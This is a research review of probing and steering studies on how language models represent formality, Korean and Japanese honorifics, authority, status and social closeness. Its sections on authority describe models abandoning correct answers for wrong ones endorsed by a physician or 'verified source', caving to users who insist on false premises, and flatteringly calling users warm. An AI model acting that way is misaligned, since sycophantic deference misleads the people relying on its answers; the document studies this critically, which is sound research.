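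The shared features may also represent something narrower than informality, or something related to it. The slang senses of "fire" and "sick" express enthusiasm as well as casualness, and many of the steering prompts ask for an opinion. Kialy and colleagues found that the two strongest features promote words like "dudes" and "vibes", but also "awesome" and "coolest". They acknowledge that slang and literal uses can differ in meaning, topic and emotion, and describe the features as strongly associated with informal register, not as a pure representation of it. A direct test would compare formal text with casual versions that are no more enthusiastic.

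### Honorifics separate two kinds of respect

A rating from informal to formal puts everything on one scale. Korean grammar doesn't allow this, because it marks respect for the person who performs an action separately from politeness towards the listener. Steinborn, Maronikolakis and Schütze (2023), in *Politeness Stereotypes and Attack Vectors*, set out the forms for Korean and Japanese. The Korean verb "to do" has these common ones:

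| Style towards the listener | Ordinary subject | Respected subject |
|---|---|---|
| Casual | 해 (hae) | 하셔 (hasyeo) |
| Polite, informal | 해요 (haeyo) | 하셔요 (hasyeoyo) |
| Polite, formal | 합니다 (hamnida) | 하십니다 (hasimnida) |

In Korean, a girl who tells her brother what their grandmother is doing can use *hasyeo*, which is respectful towards the grandmother and casual towards the brother. If she tells a teacher what her brother is doing, she can use *haeyo*, which is polite to the teacher but doesn't show special respect for the brother. It isn't clear which sentence should score higher on a single scale of formality. Japanese has a similar distinction, as well as humble forms that speakers use for their own actions.

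The choice of style towards the listener still mixes several social factors. According to *Building Korean linguistic resource for NLU data generation* (2026), Korean has six such styles. Four are formal and depend on the social positions of speaker and listener, and two are informal and used between people with some degree of intimacy. *LoCar* (2026), which tests whether in-car voice assistants use the right style, describes the polite formal style as suitable both for strangers and for people who deserve high respect. A probe that detects this style could therefore be detecting distance or power, as could a probe for French *vous*. The marker for a respected subject is more useful here because a researcher can change it while keeping the listener and the style the same. For example, *hae* and *hasyeo* are nearly a minimal pair for respect towards a third person.

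A researcher could fit one direction to the difference between the columns of the table, using all three styles, and another to the difference between the rows, using both kinds of subject. If the model has one general formality axis, the two directions should be similar, and each should predict the other's labels. If it represents the two kinds of respect separately, the cosine between the directions should be near zero, and neither should predict the other's labels. Steinborn and colleagues had 107 Korean verbs in all six forms, which would already give 642 examples.

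Most work on honorifics has instead measured what models write or predict. Steinborn and colleagues hid the pronoun in sentences of the form "___ said 'I will study'" and compared how probable "he" and "she" were. Their models associated "she" most with polite informal speech, and "he" more with formal and rude speech. *Women, Infamous, and Exotic Beings* (2025) examines which honorifics models choose for people described in Hindi and Bengali. It calls this "probing", but it prompts the models and examines the text they write. *Analyzing Syntactic Generalization Capacity of Pre-trained Language Models on Japanese Honorific Conversion* (2023) also tests behaviour. A model could do well or badly on any of these tasks without having a linear direction for respect.

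*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) describes model features that respond to Korean verb endings for tense or politeness from about layer 9, and to honorifics at layer 10. This is consistent with separate representations of the two kinds of respect, but a description of what activates a feature doesn't show how those representations are arranged relative to each other.

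Florian Braun (2026), in *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models*, fitted a linear probe for Japanese honorifics in TinySwallow-1.5B, a Japanese model with 28 layers. Each of 56 items had two versions of a scenario that called for different registers. In one version, for example, a junior employee addresses a client's senior manager. The probe used the activation at the scenario's last token, before the model had written any verb. It reached a balanced accuracy of 0.96 at layer 15, and a difference-of-means direction reached 0.95 at layer 27. A random direction scored 0.64.

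The probe shows that the activation holds information about which scenario the model has just processed. It may not show that the model represents honorific register, because the scenarios describe the relationship in words, and a probe that detects something like "senior manager" would also succeed. Braun found this kind of problem with his probe for indirect refusals. It scored 0.95, but he concluded that it was misleading, partly because the two versions of the prompt differed in more ways than intended. He trusts the honorific probe because the model's preferred ending changed with the scenario on 52 of 56 items (93 per cent).

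That figure is inconsistent with his other results. The model preferred the correct ending on 31 of the 56 items in one version of the scenario and on 19 in the other. If the correct ending is the same in both versions, the preference can have changed on at most 31 + 19 = 50 items. If the correct ending changes with the scenario, the model was right both times or wrong both times on every item where its preference changed. Only the other four items could then make the two counts differ, and four items can't produce a difference of 12. Until someone resolves this, the experiment is evidence that a probe can detect the scenario, but not that the model uses that information to choose an honorific.

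### Contractions and the model's picture of the user

Changing "I'm" to "I am" makes a sentence slightly more formal without changing its meaning. *What gives you away*, a 2026 forum post, measured how far this and nine other kinds of edit moved five linear probes in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which estimated the user's age, gender, education, socioeconomic status and mood. The other edits included emojis, slang, more complex grammar and British spelling. Each was made separately to neutral chatbot messages on subjects such as travel, cooking and money, giving 520 minimal pairs from 48 messages.

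Expanding contractions had almost no effect on any of the five probes, but other changes that affect formality did. Slang moved the gender probe 8.9 standard deviations further than random edits did, and also moved the probes for socioeconomic status and mood. More complex grammar tended to raise the estimate of education. Writing in lower case or leaving out punctuation lowered the predicted education level in 7 per cent of pairs and never raised it. Repeating the experiment with new probes trained on three larger models, from the Gemma, Llama and OLMo families, gave much the same pattern of effects, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.92 with the first model.

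If the model combined every sign of formality into one score, and its representation of the user depended on that score, then expanding a contraction should have moved the same probes as removing slang, only less. The near-zero result is weak evidence against this account, because one contraction is a very small change and its effect may have been too small to measure. The experiment is also a single informal study by one person, who wrote the pairs with the help of an AI model. The most important limitation is that none of the five probes measured formality. Expanding a contraction could move an activation along a formality direction without changing the model's estimate of the user's age or education, and the experiment would not have detected it.

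## Do models have a direction for power, status or authority?

Social psychologists count it as power both when a patient follows a doctor's advice because the doctor probably knows best and when a nurse follows the same doctor's orders because the doctor could complain to her manager. In *The Shape of Power*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) label film dialogue using French and Raven's list, in which expert power rests on knowledge, coercive power on threats, reward power on incentives, and legitimate power on an accepted right to command. Brown and Gilman define power as control over another person's behaviour, which fits threats, rewards and commands better than it fits knowledge.

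Two 2026 experiments on authority inside language models concern the credibility of sources. In both, researchers attributed a wrong answer to a trustworthy-sounding source and counted how often the model adopted it. Credibility differs from rank, since a junior virologist is more credible on viruses than the economist who runs her institute but ranks below him. The experiments are still relevant because a model with one general direction for authority would probably use it for both credibility and rank. Their results seem to contradict each other. An averaged authority vector changed almost no answers to medical questions, but up to 59 per cent of answers to trivia questions.

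### Wrong answers from four medical ranks

Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, tested three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. After the four options, they added a hint that a first-year medical student, a third-year student, a chief resident or a board-certified physician "thinks the answer is B", where B was wrong. Only the person's rank changed, while the wording and the wrong letter stayed the same.

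With the physician's hint, accuracy fell to 15 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B, 29 per cent in Qwen3-8B and 34 per cent in Gemma-2-9B. The effect shrank with each lower rank. In Gemma, the chief resident's hint changed 291 answers, the third-year student's 117 and the first-year student's 68. Joswin and colleagues report an accuracy of roughly 60 per cent without hints. But they also say they compared only questions that each model had answered correctly without a hint, which would make the starting accuracy 100 per cent, so the exact size of the drop is unclear.

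The models treat the four ranks differently, and in the right order. This doesn't show that they represent rank itself, because a physician is also more likely than a student to be right. A hint from the hospital's finance director, who may outrank most physicians but has no medical training, would help separate rank from expertise. The effect also depends on how the prompt expresses authority. According to Joswin and colleagues, an earlier study by Wang and colleagues found that stated expertise made a difference of no more than 4.4 per cent, but the speakers in that study described their own skill level, often in a subject unrelated to the question.

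Joswin and colleagues studied how Gemma and Qwen represent the ranks. For each rank, they subtracted the activation without a hint from the activation with one and averaged the differences over questions to get a single vector. They then used principal component analysis to find the direction along which each model's four vectors vary most. This direction accounted for 91.0 per cent of the variance in Gemma and 81.9 per cent in Qwen.

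These figures are weaker evidence for an axis of authority than they appear, because they come from only four points. The physician is at one end and the other three ranks cluster at the other. If those three had coincided exactly, a single direction would have accounted for all the variance, whatever set the physician apart, such as being the only one of the four who has finished training. A scale of authority should also spread out the lower ranks. The chief resident's hint changed more than four times as many of Gemma's answers as the first-year student's, yet the two are close together along this direction.

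### Does the hint erase the right answer?

Joswin and colleagues used the logit lens to find the layer at which each model's answer changed. This method compares the output of earlier layers with the vocabulary vectors, as the model itself does after its last layer. The hinted letter overtook the correct one at layer 17 in Llama, 28 in Gemma and 29 in Qwen, and stayed ahead in later layers. They argue that at this point the physician's hint erases the model's representation of the correct answer.

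Their main evidence comes from linear and nonlinear probes that predict the correct letter from the activations. They trained the probes on prompts without hints and tested them on prompts with hints. The probes' accuracy fell from above 0.9 to about 0.05 on the questions where the physician's hint changed Gemma's answer, but they still worked on the questions where it didn't.

Guessing among four letters would give an accuracy of 0.25, so a probe that is right only 5 per cent of the time must be detecting the hinted letter and predicting it. This shows that the hinted letter is readable, but not that the correct one is gone. Suppose a model's scores for A, B, C and D are 0, 0, 3 and 0 without a hint, and C is correct. A hint raises B to 5 and changes nothing else. The probe now predicts B every time, so its accuracy is zero. The logit lens would also show a collapse, with the probability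 of C falling from 0.87 to 0.12, because probabilities must add up to 1. But the score for C is still 3, well above those for A and D.

Joswin and colleagues reason that if even a nonlinear probe fails, the correct answer can't simply have moved to another part of the activation space. But the nonlinear probe wasn't trained on hinted prompts either, so it couldn't have learned where the answer had moved. A better test would be to train a new probe on hinted prompts to choose among the three letters not named in the hint. An accuracy clearly above one in three would show that the activations still encode the correct letter.

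Some of their other results suggest that knowledge of the correct answer often does survive. The probes did less badly on questions where a lower-ranking person's hint had changed the answer, and the correct letter was sometimes still readable even though the model chose the wrong one. When asked to reason step by step, Gemma in one case worked out correctly that a diabetic patient would have low pH and low bicarbonate, then chose the physician's option, which had high bicarbonate. Gemma still had the knowledge but matched it to the wrong letter. In another case, Qwen instead changed its diagnosis of a newborn to fit the physician's answer. These are single examples that Joswin and colleagues selected, so they don't show which pattern is more common.

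### Averaging away the answer

For steering, Joswin and colleagues computed two differences for each question, both at the last token of the prompt and at the layer where the hinted letter takes the lead:

hint vector = h(physician) − h(no hint)

authority vector = h(physician) − h(first-year student)

They took the questions where the physician's hint had worked, removed the hint, and added each question's own hint vector to the activation. This changed 63 to 82 per cent of the answers to the hinted letter. Adding the average of all the hint vectors instead changed at most 7 per cent, no more than a random vector did. They concluded that the models have no general direction for "trust this more", and that the authority signal depends on the content of each question.

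The success of the individual vectors is weak evidence about authority, because adding h(physician) − h(no hint) to h(no hint) gives exactly h(physician). The experiment therefore copies the whole activation from the hinted run, including the model's new answer. It shows that by this layer the last token's activation contains most of the information that determines the answer, whatever caused the answer to change.

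The average hint vector may have failed because it no longer favoured any answer. Suppose an activation has one number for each of the letters A to D and a fifth for trust in the hint. In one question the correct answer is C and the physician suggests B, so the hint vector is (0, 1, −1, 0, 1). In another, the correct answer is B and the physician suggests C, which gives (0, −1, 1, 0, 1). The average is (0, 0, 0, 0, 1), which is a perfect direction for trust. Steering with it would still not change the answer, because it favours no letter and the prompt contains no hint to trust.

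The authority vector allows a fairer test, because the first-year student's prompt already contains the wrong letter. A direction for trust would only have to increase the weight the model gives that letter. When Joswin and colleagues added the average authority vector to the prompts with lower-ranking people, it had a negligible effect. This is the best evidence in their paper against a general authority direction, but they added the vector at only one token and one layer, at about the point where the hinted letter becomes the model's top answer. If the model weighs the hint earlier, or at the words that name the person's rank, adding the vector at the last token may be too late to change the answer.

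### A direction that does change answers

Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, used larger models and easier questions. Each trivia question came with two possible written answers. They added the note "According to the verified source, the answer is" before some questions, completing it with the right answer in one version and the wrong answer in another. In seven of the eight models, the wrong note changed 45 to 88 per cent of the answers that the model had got right without a note. For example, Qwen3.5-27B correctly answered that the moon Ophelia orbits Uranus, but changed its answer to Saturn when the note gave Saturn as the answer. The eighth model, Gemini-3.1-Pro, changed 0.6 per cent of its answers.

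More authoritative wording generally changed more answers. But certainty increased along with authority, since the weakest note said a wrong answer "might be" correct and the strongest said it was. The medical hints avoid this problem because every hint says that the person "thinks" the answer is B.

Kumar and Chopra fitted a direction in each of the five models whose activations they could read. Let m₀ be the average activation without a note, m₁ the average when the source endorses the right answer, and m₂ the average when it endorses the wrong one. Then

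d = (m₁ − m₀) + (m₂ − m₀)

and dividing d by its length gives the authority direction v. Using both kinds of note prevents the direction from simply meaning "wrong answer". They point out, however, that the contrast adds an endorsement as well as authority. The prompts behind m₀ have no note at all, so d could just as well mean "someone has suggested an answer". Replacing m₀ with the average for an equally confident note from an unverified source would isolate authority better.

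They then tested the direction in two ways. They added it to prompts without a note, and they removed it from prompts with a wrong note. Projection removal subtracts the part of an activation h that lies along v:

h′ = h − α(v · h)v

Setting α = 1 removes everything along v. Before removing the direction, they took out its small overlap with an "assistant axis", which separates a model's default chatbot persona from other characters it can play. Otherwise, the removal might have worked by changing the persona. All figures below are percentages.

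| Model | Right answers changed by a real note | Right answers changed by adding the direction | Wrong answers with a note, before and after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 82.9 | 58.8 | 83.4 → 64.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 65.4 | 32.7 | 59.9 → 44.0 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 82.8 | 19.0 | 82.8 → 53.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 44.9 | 16.1 | 42.7 → 5.2 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 62.9 | 10.6 | 58.7 → 55.8 |

Random vectors changed the results by only 1 or 2 percentage points, so the direction has an effect that an arbitrary disturbance doesn't. It is less clear that the direction creates trust. The prompt contains no source to trust, and with only two options, any change to a right answer makes it wrong. Guessing would change half of the right answers. OLMo-3.1 changed 59 per cent, but it had already got 53 per cent of these questions wrong. Testing whether adding the direction also turns wrong answers into right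 ones would be a useful check.

Removing the direction is stronger evidence, because a model that had merely lost its knowledge would not return to the right answer. In Qwen3.5, removal nearly eliminated the effect of the note, and the model again answered that Ophelia is a moon of Uranus. Removal also worked on questions about everyday physical tasks, which Kumar and Chopra had not used to fit the direction. Qwen3.5's wrong answers on these questions fell from 57.3 to 4.5 per cent. Some of the other recoveries are doubtful. After removal, OLMo-3.1 still wrote that Barack Obama was born in 1959, then added the correct year after an answer tag, and the scoring program counted this as correct. The experiment also didn't test whether the models could still learn from a correct source.

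The direction failed in Gemma-4. The 10.6 per cent in the table fell to 1.7 per cent when Kumar and Chopra repeated the run, and removing the direction made little difference. Yet Gemma-4 does follow the notes, and its average score along the direction rises as their wording gets stronger. Kumar and Chopra suggest that the direction reflects an endorsement but doesn't control whether the model follows it. Even the claim that it reflects an endorsement is uncertain, because a classifier trained at the chosen token could barely distinguish prompts with a wrong note from prompts without one (AUROC 0.53 to 0.60).

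### Source cues and user cues

A direction for authority in general should work the same way whoever has the authority. Kumar and Chopra compared the verified source with a user who writes "I'm a domain expert and I'm pretty sure the answer is", followed by the same wrong answer. They fitted a direction to each cue by subtracting the average activation without a cue from the average with that cue. They then removed each direction, as well as the assistant axis, from both kinds of prompt. The table gives the change in the share of wrong answers, in percentage points.

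| Model | Direction removed | Prompts with a source | Prompts with an expert user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| | user | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| | assistant | 0.0 | −0.4 |
| GPT-OSS | source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| | user | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| | assistant | +0.2 | +1.6 |
| OLMo-3.1 | source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| | user | 0.0 | −33.8 |
| | assistant | −0.7 | +2.7 |
| OLMo-2 | source | −65.9 | −46.5 |
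| | user | −2.3 | 0.0 |
| | assistant | −70.1 | −6.5 |

The results for Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS are consistent with deference to a source and deference to a user being partly separate, because removing a direction mainly affected the cue used to fit it. OLMo-3.1 fits this idea less well, because removing the source direction weakened the expert user's influence about as much as removing the user direction did. In OLMo-2, removing the assistant axis was as effective as removing the source direction, so Kumar and Chopra leave that model out of their conclusion. Their other runs at an earlier layer of OLMo-2 gave conflicting results.

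The source and user directions are almost the same, with cosines from 0.90 to 0.995, so it is surprising that removing them has different effects. In GPT-OSS the cosine is 0.995, so removing the user direction from a unit-length source direction leaves a remainder of length √(1 − 0.995²), or about 0.10. Yet removing the user direction lowered compliance with the source by only 9 points, while removing the source direction lowered it by 78. Kumar and Chopra suggest, as one interpretation, that both directions mostly represent the presence of an endorsement, while the small difference between them represents who made it. They haven't tested the two parts separately. Projection removal also takes out whatever lay along the direction before the cue appeared, which could make the effects of two similar directions differ.

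The prompts also differed in position and wording. The source's note came before the question and the user's claim after it, and only the user was "pretty sure". A second experiment controlled for both. Each prompt described the speaker as either a verified expert source or the user, then quoted the same claim. Kumar and Chopra averaged the activations over the words of the cue and computed the shift each cue caused, s for the source and u for the user. They took the difference s − u and removed its overlap with the average of s and u, to exclude what the two endorsements shared.

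In Qwen3.5, GPT-OSS and OLMo-3.1, pushing the source's prompts towards the user along this direction closed 55 to 61 per cent of the gap in compliance between the two kinds of prompt. Pushing the user's prompts towards the source increased compliance with the user. The result held for three wordings and for cues before or after the question. This is good evidence that these models represent who is speaking and that this affects their answers. But the source in these prompts is a "verified expert" and the user is usually "the user", so the direction could reflect expertise, verification or the difference between a user and anyone else.

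The original authority direction also made two models yield more often to users with no special authority. When a user kept insisting on a false premise, adding the direction raised the share of conversations in which GPT-OSS gave in from 39 to 91 per cent, and Qwen3.5's share from 45 to 63 per cent. This fits a direction for "someone has endorsed this" better than one for the authority of verified sources. The GPT-OSS figure probably overstates the effect, because the steered model fell into repetitive loops in the one conversation that Kumar and Chopra describe in detail. When steered at a lower strength in the same layer, GPT-OSS gave in less often than without steering.

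### Why the two results differ

| | Medical hints | Trivia notes |
|---|---|---|
| Models | three, with 8 to 9 billion parameters | five, with 20 to 32 billion parameters |
| Contrast | physician against no hint, or against a first-year student | verified source against no note |
| Token used to fit the vector | last token of the prompt | usually in or near the note |
| Layer used for steering | where the hinted letter takes the lead (17 to 29) | the best of three per model (2 to 16) |
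| Options | four letters | two answers in words |
| Success | the model switches to the hinted letter | the model switches to the only wrong option |

Both studies compared an endorsement with no endorsement, so that contrast explains little about why the average hint vector failed. The number of options probably matters more. In the medical experiment, the average vector had to produce one particular letter that it no longer contained, while in the trivia experiment it only had to steer the model away from the right answer.

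The token and the layer could also matter. A vector fitted near the note may capture how the model processes an endorsement, while a vector fitted at the end of the prompt mostly captures the answer it will give. (The exact positions in the trivia experiment are uncertain, because Kumar and Chopra also write that they aligned the prompts at the first word of the reply.) Kumar and Chopra also had more chances to find an effect, since they tried several layers and strengths and reported the best result. Model size could matter too, and neither study separates it from the other factors.

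Kumar and Chopra report another case in which an averaged direction helped. Mammen, Joswin and a colleague fitted a direction to the contrast between expert and novice styles of answering, and subtracting it made models less susceptible to misleading experts. So the medical result doesn't rule out a useful averaged direction. But the contrast that best isolates rank, physician minus first-year student with the same hint, produced an average that had almost no effect. The directions that changed many answers come from contrasts that include the endorsement. A more decisive experiment would be to fit the physician-student difference at the words that name the rank and add it there, in an earlier layer, to prompts with the student's hint.

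### Is the size of a social unit power?

A model can also play a powerful or a powerless character. Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Axis*, chose 75 roles at five levels, with 15 roles in each:

1. individuals, such as a worried parent
2. leaders of local groups, such as a community organizer
3. heads of organizations, such as a hospital administrator
4. heads of national institutions, such as a central bank governor
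5. national and international actors, such as the president of the World Bank

Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B each answered 240 general questions in each role, with five versions of the instructions, which gave 90,000 replies per model. Each role's vector is the average of the model's activations over the words of all its replies in that role. The Granularity Axis is the average for levels 4 and 5 minus the average for levels 1 and 2.

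At layer 18 in Qwen, the five levels have average scores of 0.5, 11.1, 17.3, 22.6 and 23.3 on this axis. The way the axis was built explains the high scores for the top two levels, but not the position of level 3, which was not used to build it, or the order of the levels within each end. The axis also nearly matches the direction along which the 75 roles vary most, with a cosine of 0.972 in Qwen and 0.960 in Llama. That direction accounts for 53 per cent of the variance in Qwen and 42 per cent in Llama. Qin and colleagues call granularity the dominant axis of social roles, but they chose the roles to vary in granularity. Roles chosen to vary in age or mood might well have a different dominant axis.

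The size of a social unit often goes with power, and the two are hard to separate in this list. A head of state ranks above a tenant facing eviction on both. But level 5 also includes a migration policy analyst and a civilizational risk analyst, who think about the whole world and command almost nobody, while level 3 includes the chief executive of a technology start-up, who can hire and fire people. The chief executive should score above the analysts if the axis represents power, and below them if it represents scale. The small gap between levels 4 and 5 weakly suggests power, because an ambassador or analyst at level 5 may have no more of it than a minister at level 4. It could also mean that the model's representation of scale changes little beyond the level of a nation.

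The steering results fit scale better than power. Qin and colleagues added the axis while the models answered questions without a role, and another model rated how broad the social perspective of each reply was, from 1 to 5. On questions that invite a personal answer, Llama's average rose from 2.0 to 3.2 and Qwen's from 2.2 to 2.7. Steering Llama in the opposite direction on general questions lowered its average from 4.5 to 3.1, but 42.5 per cent of those replies were degenerate. With stronger steering, advice about rising rents ranged from finding a roommate to reforming housing regulations. The advice about regulations takes an institution's view, but it doesn't treat the reader as a subordinate.

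The axis may also reflect the language of officials, since the activations come from the words that the models wrote in each role. All roles at level 4 and most at level 5 have formal titles, but none at level 1 do. Qin and colleagues found the same order of levels when they analysed roles with and without specific titles separately, but the two groups had different mixtures of levels. They acknowledge that this kind of analysis can combine scale, time horizon, authority and formality into one axis.

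### Rank between two people

None of the directions above was fitted to distinguish which of two people outranks the other. Experiments on conversations between models come closer to that relation, but they measure behaviour. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi, 2026) gave pairs of models roles such as principal and teacher, bishop and priest, or head chef and sous chef. It used 14 kinds of pair, and human judges saw a difference in status in 96.5 per cent of the character pairs built from them.

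All six models persuaded their partner more often when they had the higher status. Qwen-2.5-7B's success rate was 30.9 per cent in the higher role and 25.0 per cent in the lower one, and GPT-5's was 18.2 and 15.7 per cent. Status also affected the models' wording. "I", "me" and "my" made up 2.3 per cent of GPT-4.1's words in the lower role and 1.7 per cent in the higher one, where it used "we", "us" and "our" more. A probe trained on these conversations could therefore succeed by detecting pronouns.

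In *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, Barkett (2026) adapted a classic sociology experiment on deference. Two copies of GPT-4.1-nano rated the sentiment of the same film review, saw each other's rating, and could then revise their own. When the prompt labelled one "senior expert and team leader" and the other "junior trainee", the junior moved its rating towards its partner's in 59 per cent of trials and the senior did so in 24 per cent. The labels combine expertise with authority, so the junior may have deferred to either.

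Ability mattered more than the status label when Barkett paired GPT-4.1-nano with the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo. The weaker model deferred in about three-quarters of trials whatever its status. The stronger model deferred in 37 per cent of trials when it was senior and about 75 per cent when the weaker model was senior. If a direction for status exists in these models, its effect on behaviour must depend heavily on other information, such as how good the partner's answers seem.

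A probe for rank between two people would have to detect more than the meaning of job titles such as "principal" and "teacher". A police lieutenant would be a better test case than either, because lieutenants rank below captains but above sergeants. If a model represents rank as a relation, the lieutenant should score higher when talking to a sergeant than when talking to a captain. The probe should also be tested on occupations that weren't in its training data, with the speakers in both orders.

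Film dialogue could provide less artificial examples. Atif and colleagues collected 100 scenes, 38 from French films and 62 from Egyptian ones, with 15,836 annotations by native speakers. For every pair of speakers, the annotators judged the difference in power both from A to B and from B to A. They also judged the difference in social status, how familiar the two were, and their relationship. Researchers can use these labels to find characters who know each other well but differ in power, or strangers with equal power.

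The labels are less reliable for power than for most other features. In the French scenes, agreement between annotators was 0.98 for gender and 0.76 for familiarity, but 0.57 for the difference in power. When Gemini-3.1-Pro judged the same scenes, its agreement with the humans was only 0.32 on power, but 0.74 on familiarity. A probe trained on these scenes might do badly because the model has no direction for power, or because the annotators disagreed about who had power.

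## Is there a direction for social closeness?

Closeness should be easier to label than power, because the annotators of the film scenes agreed much more about how familiar two characters were than about who had power. Yet no published experiment appears to have fitted a direction to closeness inside a language model. Researchers have instead studied warmth, which is a judgement of how friendly or well-meaning one person seems. Closeness is how well two people know each other. A woman is closer to a cold brother she has known all her life than to a friendly stranger she meets on a train, even if she likes the stranger more. Closeness also differs from family membership, because siblings who grew up apart can be strangers, although a word like "brother" is usually some evidence of closeness.

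### Warmth in the activations

Social psychologists often describe impressions of people with the stereotype content model, which covers warmth (a person's intentions) and competence (their ability to act on them). Deas and McKeown (2025), in *Artificial Impressions*, tested whether linear probes could detect both in a model's representation of a prompt's writer. They used chat versions of Llama-3.2 (1 billion parameters), Llama-3.1 (8 billion) and OLMo-2 (7 billion). Each model wrote 274,830 messages from imaginary users with given traits, such as "friendly and meticulous", using 131 warmth traits and 104 competence traits, alone and in pairs. The traits served as labels, so a message written for "friendly" counted as warm.

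Deas and McKeown then gave each message back to the model that had written it. They fitted the probes to the activations of one component in each layer, and report similar trends for the residual stream. The probes were 80 to 90 per cent accurate for warmth and 75 to 85 per cent for competence. When asked whether the user was warm or cold, a model matched the label only 48 to 52 per cent of the time, because it nearly always gave the flattering answer. The match rose to between 62 and 81 per cent when the question was about the author of a quoted text.

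At most layers, the probes beat a classifier that only counts words, so they detect more than vocabulary. But the vocabulary that distinguishes warm messages doesn't reliably indicate closeness. Warm messages contained more terms like "wondering", "could" and "might". People write "I was wondering if you could help me" to someone they don't know well, while an old friend might just write "help me with this", so a warmth probe could score the stranger's message higher. Informal words that friends use freely, such as "yeah" and "gonna", were typical of the low-competence messages. The Llama-3.1 probes also rated texts in African American Language as less competent, and slightly less warm, than parallel texts in mainstream white English.

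Deas and McKeown applied the probes to the opening messages of 2,000 real conversations to see whether these impressions predicted anything about the replies. A larger model, Llama-3.1 with 405 billion parameters, rated the replies. All three models gave higher-rated replies to messages with higher predicted warmth and competence. Replies also contained fewer hedging expressions when the writer seemed competent, with an estimated drop of 50 to 69 per cent as the predicted probability of competence goes from 0 to 1. Warmth had no consistent relation to hedging. These are correlations, and a clear, courteous question may be easier to answer well, whatever impression the model has of its writer.

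### The model's own stereotypes as labels

Wu, Li and Xue (2026), in *SCoUT*, looked for warmth and competence in how models represent social groups. They chose 98 groups, such as doctors, lawyers and housekeepers, and repeatedly asked a model which of two groups was warmer, or more competent. Their main results come from Llama-3.3 with 70 billion parameters. From these choices they estimated a score uᵢ and a spread σᵢ for each group:

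P(i chosen over j) = Φ((uᵢ − uⱼ) / √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²))

Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the difference in scores into a probability. If two scores differ by 1 and both spreads are 1, the model should choose the higher-scoring group 76 per cent of the time. The resulting labels are the model's own stereotypes, so a probe that predicts them may not agree with human ratings.

Wu and colleagues then gave the model a neutral prompt about each group and used ridge regression to predict the group's score from the output of each attention head. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. The rank correlation between predicted and actual scores reached 0.83 for warmth and 0.90 for competence. These are the best results among thousands of heads, and Wu and colleagues don't report leaving any groups out of the fitting. Each head in this model outputs 128 numbers,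 which is more than the number of groups, so the probes could partly have fitted noise.

The researchers also tested the probes fitted to the groups on new material, which is more convincing. They put words that people had rated for warmth or competence into the sentence "The person is known as … by others". On average, the 25 warmest words scored higher than the 25 coldest, and the same was true of competence.

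To steer the model, Wu and colleagues added a multiple α of the probe's weights to the outputs of the most sensitive heads while the model wrote reviews of professors. A separate classifier scored how communal the wording was (roughly, how much it presented the professor as caring and helpful). The average score was 57.5 without steering, 40.4 at α = −30 and 86.7 at α = 30. At α = −30, the score fell for seven of the eight combinations of race and gender but rose for Hispanic men. Wu and colleagues report no comparison with random vectors, so it is unclear how much of the change is specific to warmth.

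One steering example shows why a warmth direction differs from a closeness direction. The model described a chief executive meeting a stranger on the street. The executive was guarded with negative steering and friendly and helpful with positive steering, but the two people were strangers in both cases.

Other work on warm behaviour has the same limitation. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026) again found that warmth and competence were the two dominant axes among 385 trait directions in Qwen2.5-7B, but each trait describes a single character rather than a relationship. *From Passive to Persuasive* (2025) argues that stances such as empathy are approximately linear, because a direction for them still worked on dialogues that hadn't been used to find it. But empathy doesn't require closeness, since a counsellor can show it to a client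 at a first meeting.

The steering experiment most relevant to closeness is about the relationship between a model and its user. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) trained a vector that makes Llama-3.1-70B more "relationship-seeking". Adding the vector produces humour, simulated emotion and gradual self-disclosure, while subtracting it makes the model cold and formal. In a trial with 2,028 British adults, people who talked to the relationship-seeking versions scored about 10 points higher on average for feeling connected and understood.

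The vector combines warmth, informality and self-disclosure, so its effect can't be attributed to closeness alone. It also doesn't track familiarity. Each participant talked to the model on about 20 weekdays, but the steering strength stayed the same as their shared history grew. Participants felt less connected and understood over the four weeks.

### Who would have said this?

A model's predictions provide another way to measure closeness. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HUMT DUMT*, put different speakers in front of a text and compared how probable the results were. For closeness, one set of phrases, D⁺, contains "My friend said" and the same phrase with "partner", "girlfriend", "boyfriend", "husband" or "wife". The other set, D⁻, contains only "The stranger said". The score of a text s is

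T(s) = log [P⁺(s) / P⁻(s)]

P⁺(s) = (1/n) Σᵢ Σ_w P(w + s)

The inner sum runs over the phrases w in D⁺, and w + s is the phrase followed by the first 300 characters of the text. The outer sum averages over n = 100 repetitions. P⁻ is computed the same way from D⁻. The probabilities come from GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. If the text is three times as probable with the close speakers as with the stranger, the score is log 3, or about 1.1.

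A score of zero isn't necessarily neutral, because the formula includes the probability of the opening phrase, and there are six close phrases but only one distant phrase. Even so, the sign of the score agreed with human judgements more often than expected by chance. Four annotators judged 120 texts for each social dimension, and they agreed more about closeness than about warmth.

Cheng and colleagues also built a warmth score, which contrasts speakers such as "the mentor" and "the idol" with speakers such as "the enemy" and "the dictator". They compared the closeness and warmth scores with a score for human-like tone, which contrasts "He said" and "She said" with "It said". In text written by language models, human-like tone correlated at 0.87 with closeness but only 0.45 with warmth. If these figures come from the same texts, the correlation between closeness and warmth can't be above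 about 0.83, so the two scores differ somewhat even though the phrases for both include "friend" and "stranger".

The closeness score may largely reflect whether a text resembles conversation or reference writing. "Thank you for sharing that" scores as close, and a sentence explaining what a capybara is scores as distant. "David has 2 brothers" also scores as close, although nothing in it indicates how well the speaker knows the listener. Texts with high scores contain more pronouns such as "I" and "you" and have shorter words and sentences than texts with low scores.

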